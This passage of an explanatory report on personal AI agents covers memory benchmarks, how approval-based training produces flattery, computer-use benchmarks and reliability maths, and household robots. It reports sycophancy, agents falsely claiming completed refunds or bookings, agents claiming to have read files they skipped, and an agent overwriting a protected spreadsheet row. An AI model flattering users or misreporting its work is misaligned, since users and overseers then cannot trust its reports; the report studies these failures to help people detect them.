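Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version of the assistance game for chat, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. Because the task is hidden, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. But the judge would decide what counts as success, so if it were wrong about what people want, the assistant would learn the same mistake. For now, the assistance game is more useful for judging agents than for building them.

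### Memories that go out of date

Tests of memory started with recall, which is the easier part. According to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), PersonaMem, a benchmark that follows an invented user through many conversations, tests recall of facts the user mentioned and also understanding of how a preference developed and why it changed. The reason matters to a servant because if the daughter switched from trains to coaches during a strike, and did so because of it, she will probably want trains again when it ends.

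These tests are still easy compared with years of service. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that PersonaMem spreads its updates over at most three conversations, and LongMemEval, another widely used benchmark, over at most two. LongMemEval's automatic grader is also instructed to accept an answer that gives outdated information as long as the updated answer is there too, according to the instructions reproduced in *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026). That may be good enough for a chatbot, but an agent that has both the father's old address and his new one on file has to choose between them when it sends his medicines.

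*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a fact has expired when nobody tells them. In one example, a user says she enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later, she mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball. She never says that she has stopped cycling, but the agent should infer that she has. Language models generated the benchmark's 400 scenarios, and experts reviewed them. The two relevant conversations are hidden among unrelated ones in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

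Each scenario came with three questions. One was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. Another was based on the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a plan for this week's commute. In half the scenarios, the new remark concerned the same fact, as when someone in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the rest, it concerned a different change that affected the old fact, as with the broken leg.

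| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

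The figures are percentages of correct answers, with same-fact scenarios before the slash and knock-on scenarios after it. LightMem is an existing memory program, and CUPMem is a prototype by Chao and colleagues. Four other memory programs scored between 5% and 8.3%, no better than GPT-4o-mini did without them. That model was already old and small, so we can infer little from their scores about how the same programs would perform with a strong one. Suppliers have also released stronger models since the test.

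The models typically erred by going along with requests based on facts they could tell were out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the same-fact changes when asked directly, but corrected only 30% of the requests that took the old fact for granted. People's requests are full of assumptions, so this failure matters. The test may be too strict here, though, because a request can itself be new information. Someone who asks for a bike maintenance plan months after breaking her leg may well be cycling again, and a good servant would ask whether she is.

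Retrieval explains part of the problem. Notes about cycling resemble a question about commuting more closely than a note about a broken leg does, so they come up first. But better retrieval wouldn't be enough. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or took it for granted. Even when it had the new evidence, it failed 99% of the questions that took the old fact for granted. One reason is that it had rarely marked the old notes as outdated when the new evidence came in.

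CUPMem does this work when it stores a note. It looks for older notes that the new information might affect, including ones on other subjects, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire them. *TransMem* (2026) describes a related approach that stores each change of preference as a separate record, so the agent can retrieve the change along with the facts. CUPMem had by far the best overall score, though its inventors also wrote the test. On ordinary requests, which are most of what a servant gets, it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the whole history, so it would be sensible to try combining the two methods.

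Permissions can go out of date too. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an agent must stop treating a stored fact as permission to act when the authority behind it lapses. If the father let the agent use his pharmacy account while he was in hospital, the agent's note of that permission should expire when he comes home, even though it was true when stored.

### How training on approval produces flattery

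Going along with an outdated assumption is a mild case of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user when it should correct her. Even a casual opinion can cause this. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports experiments in which models agreed 63.7% of the time on average when a user stated a mistaken belief. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

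OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response.

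*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a small bias into a large one. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the score the reward model gives the answer, and β measures how hard the supplier pushes for high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time if β = 2 and 76% of the time if β = 4. If correction scored half a point higher instead, the same training would reduce agreement.

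Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with her and 64 that corrected her, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but on that large minority, training a model to maximise these scores would make it more likely to agree with the user's mistake.

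The bias presumably comes from the raters, but they don't simply like being flattered. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and when they did, the user was often right. The collections differed sharply when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

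This counts against the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can remove flattery, because a choice between two answers never captures everything people want. Such choices do lose information, but the size and even the direction of the bias seem to depend on who rates the answers and what they think their job is. A thumbs-up button is a bad case because the person rating the answer is the one whose opinion is at stake. Replacing people with an automatic judge doesn't reliably fix the problem either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write criteria for grading "supportiveness", its criteria penalised answers for challenging the user.

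Remembering facts about a user can also make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, both with and without a paragraph about the user placed before the message. A paragraph describing the right user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a description of somebody else changed little. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to these descriptions, not how often people meet flattery in practice.

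Other studies also found that memory makes most models more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, linked stored profiles to 45% more agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% more in Claude Sonnet 4, but found no significant change in GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory programs produced more flattery than models that read the plain chat history, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes. A builder who wants the agent to know its user therefore has to keep that knowledge from affecting answers on matters of fact. Users can check for this effect by asking an important question again with memory switched off.

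### What people choose and what they want on reflection

CALO's calendar, the thumbs-up button and most stored preferences all rest on the idea that people's choices reveal what they want. They often do. If the daughter picks an aisle seat on every trip, the servant can book her next one without a theory of her preferences.

A user's choices mislead an agent when she doesn't know all her options. She may always take the slow train because she has never heard of the fast one, and an agent that imitates her will keep booking the slow one. Her choices also depend on what she is offered. An agent that shows her three hotels learns which of them she prefers, but not whether she would have liked another hotel much more. An agent that influences her choices can also mistake the effects of that influence for her own preferences.

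The hardest case is a conflict between what Tina wants now and what she would want after thinking about it. James's reminder about the neighbour's flowers is an example. If he had learned from thumbs-up ratings given on the spot, he would probably have stopped reminding her. But if asked a week later, she might well be glad he had reminded her. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its withdrawn update and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A critic objected in the LessWrong post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

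Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it is hard to measure. Users can report it only weeks later, when it is no longer clear which of the agent's actions caused it. They can also be satisfied with bad service if they never find out what they lost because of it.

An agent that overrides what the daughter says because it has calculated what she "really" wants is worse than a flatterer, since she can at least ignore flattery. The assistance game doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that the user has a goal and acts on it, and the builder still has to decide how far her actions might depart from what she would want on reflection.

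The safest evidence is what she says when she isn't under pressure. She can tell the agent in advance to remind her of promises even when she complains, and to correct her about her father's medicines even when she sounds sure. The agent should store these as dated instructions and show them to her from time to time so that she can change them. They will cover only a small part of her life, and for the rest the agent should treat her choices as fallible evidence of what she wants.

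## Carrying out errands on computers reliably

Even when the agent knows that the daughter needs the early train, it still has to buy the ticket. The railway, the dentist and the pharmacy each run their own software, and none of them built it for her agent.

### Programming interfaces and screens

A programming interface lets one program send requests to another in a fixed format. The agent sends the railway two stations, a date and a latest arrival time, and receives a list of trains and prices. If the railway has no such interface, or doesn't let the agent use it, the agent can operate the screen instead. On each turn of its loop, the agent then gives the language model a new picture of the screen, and the model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point.

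A programming interface is quicker and cheaper to use, and the agent can tell from the reply whether the booking went through. But someone has to build and maintain the interface, and it may cover only part of the service, such as selling seats without letting the buyer choose which way they face. An agent that uses the screen has access to everything the firm offers its human customers, and the user can watch it work, but it may misread a page or click in the wrong place.

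Researchers once expected programs to run errands by exchanging data directly with other programs. Kirrane (2021), in *Intelligent Software Web Agents*, retells a scenario that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and his colleagues wrote around the turn of the millennium. Lucy and Pete's mother needs regular physiotherapy. Lucy's agent fetches the prescription from the doctor's agent, gets a list of well-rated physiotherapists within 20 miles from the insurer's agent, and matches their free appointments to both Lucy's and Pete's calendars. Pete dislikes the long drive, so his agent makes a new plan. Two decades later, Kirrane found that this vision had not been realized. It required doctors, insurers and clinics to publish their data in a form that programs could read, and few had a reason to do so before the others did.

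The scheduling assistants of about 2015 avoided the problem by using e-mail, which everybody already had. MIT Technology Review's *Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant?* (2015) describes Amy, a program that arranged meetings by writing to the people involved. It handled every style of writing the reporter tried, and sent a question when the venue was unclear. When he wanted it to remind a colleague to bring a laptop, it replied politely that he should ask the colleague himself. Its makers had restricted it to scheduling, hoping this would make conversation manageable. Even then, a misunderstanding could send an important client to a meeting at the wrong time.

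Today's agents take on far more than earlier ones and work through both code and the screen, in proportions that vary by model. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the screen.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also made different mistakes. In a purchasing job, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked in the spreadsheet on screen and left the protected row intact, but missed a colleague's approval. Agents that work through the screen can also fail on timing. In a travel booking, an advertisement drifted across the page, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked, a difficulty a person would hardly notice.

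A sensible builder has the agent use a programming interface where there is one and then check the result on the page a customer would see, because changing the underlying data can leave the visible document or booking wrong. Some sites shut agents out altogether, which is a problem when the user has no choice of site, as with her father's pharmacy. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped 12 tasks on live websites because the site blocked automated access or didn't load.

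### The digital part of the hospital visit

No published test covers this errand, so the entries in the right-hand column are judgements based on tests of similar work. "Routine" means a good agent will nearly always get the step right.

| Step | How the agent does it | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the discharge date in the hospital's message | Mail interface | Routine |
| Spot the clash with Friday's dentist's appointment | Calendar interface | Routine |
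| Find trains that arrive before the father does | Railway's search, by interface or screen | Routine |
| Buy the ticket, with a forward-facing seat | Usually the screen, with a pause for the daughter to approve the payment | Often works, but needs checking |
| Move the dentist's appointment | Online form or e-mail | Routine to request, but depends on a reply |
| Order the medicines for delivery to the father's new address | Pharmacy's website, through the father's account | Unreliable |
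| Notice on Wednesday that the discharge has moved to Friday, and change the other arrangements | Repeated checks of the mail, then most of the steps above again | Unreliable |
| Report what it has and hasn't done | Message to the daughter | Easy to write, but she can't rely on it |

Agents are unreliable at steps that require them to combine information from several accounts, wait for other people, and revise a plan already under way. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to similar causes. Agents handled individual actions well, but they dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check.

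### Tests of whole errands

Three other benchmarks from 2026 have tasks that resemble personal errands. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the computer of a fictional office manager, with 2,398 e-mails, 1,812 bank transactions and accounts on 17 imitation websites. Its tasks adapt requests that people discussed in the online community around OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one, the agent must pay back a friend after checking that she is among the user's contacts. *ClawBench* (2026) uses real websites for purchases, appointments and job applications, but intercepts the last click so that nobody receives an unwanted order. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on researching, comparing and planning on the live web, for example to find a flat within a budget.

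| Benchmark | Tasks | Rule for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0*, June | 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours | Full marks on the final state of the computer | Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% |
| Jang and colleagues, June | 184 errands for one fictional person | Every item on the task's list, which has 6.5 items on average | Claude Opus 4.6, 55.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, November | 77 everyday tasks on the live web | At least 85% overall, and no part below 3 out of 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, 54.55% |

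Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks in *ClawBench*, which span 144 platforms. These percentages are not comparable, because the tasks, rules and models all differ.

A reported score depends as much on the scoring rule as on the model. *OSWorld 2.0* divides each job into about 27 checkpoints on average and also awards partial credit. With partial credit, the run that completed 20.6% of the jobs scored 54.8%. A later partial-credit score of, say, 60% would be a modest improvement on June's best run, but it would look like a threefold improvement if compared with the 20.6%. Partial credit helps researchers see progress, but a user still has to reopen an expense claim that lacks one receipt.

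Agents succeed much less often on longer jobs. On the original OSWorld, where the typical job takes a person two minutes, Opus 4.8 succeeded 83.5% of the time. In the new version, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The best run cost about $72 per job and finished about one job in five, so each finished job cost around $350.

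The errands in Jang and colleagues' study are much more like the hospital visit. Opus 4.6 met 82% of the individual requirements and fully completed 55% of the errands. It completed 36% of the errands that involved seven or more applications, and GPT-5.5 completed 4.5% of them. Every account was already logged in, so the agents didn't have to handle the passwords and security codes that interrupt real errands.

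EverydayBench is the best guide to recent models, though its tasks end in a recommendation or a plan, leaving the user to carry it out. Across 23 combinations of model and agent software, only 32.3% of runs passed. Even the strongest agents lost most marks on research, often because they claimed more than the pages they cited supported. A language model marked the runs and agreed with human markers about as well as they agreed with each other.

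Huang and colleagues marked the same answers to this benchmark again later, against the web as it then stood. The average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and 61% after 30, as prices and availability changed. A servant that plans a trip three weeks ahead therefore has to check its plan again before acting on it. The researchers also discarded runs that crashed or timed out, and repeated them until one ran cleanly. This is a fair way to compare models, but it overstates how well they would serve a user, who has to live with the crashes.

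### Service dialogues

Other tests have the agent work as a customer service clerk. In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent must follow the firm's written rules as it uses tools to look up and change records. *CAST* (2026) reports that the original version has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. At the end of each task, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so an agent that cancels the wrong flight gets no credit, however pleasant the conversation was. The successor, tau2-bench, adds telephone support, in which the customer must also operate the phone.

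In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 of these conversations from eight families of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents succeeded in 78% of both the airline and the shop conversations, and in 89% of the telephone support conversations. These rates are much higher than in the tests of whole errands, partly because a clerk has about a dozen tools and a rule book, while a servant has to work out how to deal with each firm.

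The figures also contain errors that understate or overstate agents' reliability. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tau-bench tasks still have no solution or no single correct answer, which penalises good agents, and that the benchmark's method of combining scores inflates some models' results. An audit by Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found that 27 to 78% of the recorded successes, depending on the model, broke the prescribed procedure, for example by skipping a required check.

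*ShellBench* (2026) summarises two more benchmarks, in which the agent again works for a user. AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday applications and fails agents that make changes nobody asked for. Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone where messages and events keep arriving while the agent works, as they would during the week before the hospital visit.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to put very different tasks on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) time people on a range of tasks, then fit a curve that relates each model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model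 itself takes.

A servant needs to succeed more than half the time, so a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, is more useful than its 50% horizon. It is also much shorter. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

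The same curve gives a rough idea of still stricter standards. If t is the length of the task for a person, H the 50% horizon and p the probability of success, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^a

The two horizons of Opus 4.5 imply that a is about 0.58. Delegating the father's medicines without a later check was worthwhile only if the agent succeeded at least 96.5% of the time. At p = 0.965, t is about one minute. Newer models do far better. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours. If its curve had the same slope, its 96.5% horizon would be about 9 minutes. These exact numbers are unreliable, because they extend the curve into a region where a few faulty tasks could change it completely. But an 80% horizon of several hours is clearly a poor guide to how well an agent can do work that must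 succeed nearly every time.

The measurements also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged its collection in January 2026, METR (2026) raised its estimates for Opus 4.5 by 11% and for GPT-5 by 55%. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models for lack of capacity. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

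A more basic reason for caution is that the tasks come mostly from software work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. The hospital visit differs on every count. For example, the pharmacy may not reply, and the ticket may not be refundable. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too harsh, since the graph does show real and rapid improvement in software work, but he is right that the number of hours doesn't carry over to other work.

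*OSWorld 2.0* supports him on this point. Only 11% of the jobs that take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard, often because they required quick reactions or close attention to a picture or video.

Results from real workplaces are lower still. Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These times are shorter than METR's 4 hours partly because METR times generally skilled people, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for vague tasks and faulty tools, so it depends heavily on judgement. Even so, the remaining gap is large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2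 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Why one success is weak evidence

If the agent books the right train once, the daughter knows that it can, but not how often it will. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time is less than twice as likely to get the first booking right as one that succeeds half the time, so a single success hardly helps her tell them apart.

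A long errand gives an agent many chances to fail, so a small difference in how often it gets each step right can decide whether it is useful. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, the whole errand succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 82% of 20-step errands, while one that gets 95% right would complete about 36%.

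The chance of avoiding any mistake also falls as an errand is repeated. If an agent orders the father's medicines correctly 80% of the time, it has a 17% chance of getting eight monthly orders right in a row.

Tau-bench measures this with a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds k times out of k on the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

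pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials. Its ordinary success rate is 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Some reports instead give the chance of at least one success in k tries, usually written pass@k. For this agent and four tries, that is 100%, since it only failed twice. This is the right measure for someone who wants one good logo out of four, and the wrong one for someone who wants medicine every month.

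An average over tasks also hides whether an agent fails occasionally on every errand or consistently on a few. An agent with an average of 80% might succeed 80% of the time on every errand, or it might always succeed on four errands and always fail on the fifth. The user can learn within a few weeks to keep the fifth errand for herself, but if the agent sometimes fails at everything, no errand is safe to leave to it. Researchers who want to measure reliability separately from ability, as in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), therefore need to test each task more than once.

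The formula p^n underestimates the success rate of agents whose errors come in clusters. In MyPCBench, Opus 4.6 met 82% of the requirements, with 6.5 requirements per errand on average. If it had missed them independently, it would have completed about 27% of the errands, but it completed 55%. This comparison is rough, because requirements aren't steps and the errands vary in length, but it suggests that several things tend to go wrong in the same errand, perhaps because they all follow from one early mistake. If so, a check that catches the early mistake can prevent the others.

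### Checking, retrying and undoing

Suppose a check after each step catches a share d of the errors, and the agent then tries the step once more. The chance of getting the step right rises from p to

q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

where r is the chance that the second try succeeds. Take the agent that gets 95% of its steps right. If the check catches 80% of its errors and the second try is as good as the first, q is 98.8%, and the agent completes 79% of its 20-step errands instead of 36%. But an agent that misread the date the first time may well misread it again. If only half of the second tries succeed, it completes 54%.

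Agents still do little of this repair on their own. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each analysed model's effort, even though uncorrected mistakes caused many of the failures. Some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. A builder therefore has to put the checks into the program around the model.

The most dependable check is to read the result back from the system that records it. After buying the ticket, the program opens the railway's list of bookings and compares the date, arrival time and seat with the requirements it wrote down at the start. Ordinary code can compare dates and amounts exactly, so the program needs a language model only for questions such as whether a message to the dentist is polite.

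A language model that reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether it succeeded is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five models as judges, with several kinds of instruction. He measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a real success, where guessing would give 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full specification of the task. The judges tended to rate agents that sounded confident as successful. A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. That is good enough to select conversations for a person to review, but not to replace checking the database.

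An agent can safely retry a request that only reads something, but retrying a purchase can buy two train tickets, because the railway may have accepted the first order even though its reply got lost. When the agent orders through a programming interface, the usual remedy is to attach a unique number to each order. If the railway supports this, it treats a second request with the same number as a repeat and sends the first result again. When the agent orders through the screen, it has to check the bookings before it presses the button again. A good program also waits longer after each failed attempt and gives up after a fixed number of attempts, so that it doesn't bombard a pharmacy whose website is down.

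Actions are easy to undo in a benchmark, where researchers restore a saved copy of the whole computer after every task. In daily life, a program can restore an old version of a file, but it can't take back a message the dentist has read. Builders therefore have the agent delay the final step, for example by drafting a message before sending it or reserving a seat before paying. If the seller doesn't take reservations, the agent can buy a refundable ticket at a higher price.

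The order of the steps matters too. If the agent confirms the discharge date, then checks that the pharmacy can deliver, and only then buys the ticket, it won't have spent money on the ticket if either of the first two steps fails.

All this checking takes time and money, and many errands don't need it. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that many customer requests are simple enough for a cheap, direct process. The hard ones involve goals that depend on each other, instructions in case the first choice fails, requests for confirmation, or changes to records. A servant agent can use these signs to decide when to be careful. It can look up a train without extra checks, but it should double-check before changing the address to which a pharmacy sends medicine.

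### Errands that last for days

The hospital visit takes perhaps an hour of work spread over a week. The language model doesn't run between steps, so if the pharmacy doesn't answer on Tuesday, the agent will try again on Wednesday only if the surrounding program has stored the open task and a time to return to it. Persistence in Iba's sense therefore depends on an ordinary list of open tasks. Each entry records what the agent is waiting for, what evidence would settle it, and when to look again.

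The program also has to start the model when something relevant happens, such as a message arriving from the hospital. Agents have trouble responding to new events even within a single session. In the purchasing job from *OSWorld 2.0*, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was busy with another request, and a later message changed the budget and the choice of supplier. Agents tended to treat such messages as background and kept to their existing plan.

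They also lost information they had found early on. In an expense claim, agents read the rules and the receipts correctly, then got details wrong in the final form hundreds of actions later. One cause is that they kept such details only in a summary of their own reasoning. In a better design, the agent writes the requirements to a separate file at the start, adds every change to it, and rereads it before any step it can't undo. For the daughter, that file might contain the discharge date, the father's new address and her dislike of travelling backwards. She can also read and correct it.

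More thinking time doesn't replace this kind of record-keeping. In *OSWorld 2.0*, using about six times as many tokens raised the best partial-credit score by only about five points. Full completion rose from 13% to about 20%, but at a steeply rising cost.

### When the agent reports work it hasn't done

Agents sometimes report success on errands they have failed, so the user doesn't know that anything is left to do. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed the booking and refunded $686 to their card, but the database contains no such refund.

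In the airline and shop conversations, 45% and 47% of the failures ended with a false claim of success, which is about one in ten of all conversations. If the agents also reported all their real successes, roughly one report of success in nine was false. In telephone support, where the customer could see whether the phone worked, false claims made up 3% of the failures. Advani suspects that independent checking keeps the agents' reports honest, but points out that one such setting can't establish the cause. On AppWorld, where the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, they recorded "success" in 76% of the failures that had a recorded result. Those models were older, and the figure excludes agent designs that always recorded success.

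Newer models still have this problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files short enough to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen just one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, they claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that they had skipped files. Opus 5 was the most candid, but it still misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

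Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, although skipping files can be reasonable if the agent finds what matters by searching. The agents were under no pressure to lie, and their prompts included a request to explain what they had covered.

Besides inventing things outright, agents overstate what they have achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies the false claims in coding agents' reports and finds that 69% of them overstate success. In the largest group, the agent claims that the work is complete when some requirement is still unmet. Other claims treat an intermediate result as proof of the final one, such as when an agent says a program will start normally but never tested the services the program depends on. An agent running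 an errand might likewise say "I have ordered the medicines" when it has only filled in a form and pressed a button.

The daughter can notice this most easily if the evidence reaches her without passing through the agent. The railway should send the ticket to her own address, and the bank should alert her to the payment. If an expected confirmation doesn't arrive, she has a reason to look. She can also enter the booking reference on the railway's website. Asking the agent whether it is sure is a much weaker check, since it may repeat the claim.

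A supplier can make it harder for the language model to give a false report by having the surrounding program write part of it. The program has a record of which tool calls it made and what they returned. It can mark the ticket as confirmed only if the railway returned a booking number, and mark the medicines as "requested, no reply" until the pharmacy accepts the order. The model can still write a friendly summary, but the daughter can compare it with a list that the model can't edit.

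If she asks the agent to read all her father's discharge papers for contradictory instructions, no outside record, such as a railway's or a bank's, will show whether it skipped a letter. The program can show which files the agent opened, but not how carefully it used them. Before she hands over the papers, she can also borrow the researchers' method and note one odd detail from a letter near the end of the pile. If the agent's report should have mentioned that detail and doesn't, she knows she has to read the papers herself.

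## Physical work in the home

The father's room still needs heating, clean sheets and a clear path to the bathroom. An agent can turn up the heating if the thermostat accepts commands over the network, but changing the sheets and moving the rug out of the path require hands.

A robot has to check its housework by looking and feeling, because no database shows whether a sheet is tucked in or a corner of the rug is still sticking out. A software agent that buys a train ticket, by contrast, can look up the booking in the railway's records. The robot also can't undo an accident, such as knocking over a lamp, by restoring a backup, as is often possible with files.

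### Why rooms are harder than websites

A household robot has to work in bedrooms that all differ, whereas a booking page is the same for every customer. In Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, the roboticist Ayonga Hereid says that factories keep things in known places, while household objects end up anywhere. The robot has to find the right object and often move others to reach it, while people and pets walk past. Robot arms are also less accurate on a moving base than on a fixed one. *SG-VLA* (2026) adds that a moving robot sees only part of the scene and has to control its base and arms together. Making a bed involves all of these difficulties because the robot has to go round to the far side.

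A sheet is hard for a robot to handle because it changes shape with every pull, so the robot has to keep finding the corners again. Rigid objects can be harder, though. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tests robots on an inexpensive set-up that other laboratories can copy. One model folded a towel in all five trials but opened an oven in only three, presumably because a towel tolerates small errors better than an oven door does.

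People can feel a glass slipping, but a camera may show it between a robot's fingers even when the grip is loose. The robot system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore also checks whether the object moves with the hand. Better hands also help, but Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO, 1X's household robot, still lacks reliable autonomy even though its hands can sense touch and control their force.

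A robot working near a frail man must also avoid hurting him. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving its moving mass m halves the energy, and halving its speed v cuts the energy to a quarter. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) puts the motors of its factory robot in the torso and moves the arms with tendons, so the arms are light and give way on contact. NEO also uses tendons and has a soft body.

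A robot with light arms can still injure people. NEO weighs about 30 kg and could fall on someone, and even a gentle robot can spill hot soup or leave a rug half rolled up. Embodied AI uses wheels because they are more stable than legs, but they can't climb stairs.

Moving slowly makes a robot safer, but the chores take longer. Battery life is a smaller problem, since NEO runs for about four hours per charge, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, which is plenty for one bedroom. Price is a bigger problem. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, while a premium robot vacuum costs around $1,400 (DroneXL, 2025). The monthly fee would also pay a $25-an-hour cleaner, who already knows how to do chores such as making a bed, for about 20 hours of work.

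### How household robots learn

The engineers who built Care-O-bot 3, a robot butler from Stuttgart, programmed its chores step by step. Today's household robots learn most of their movements from examples.

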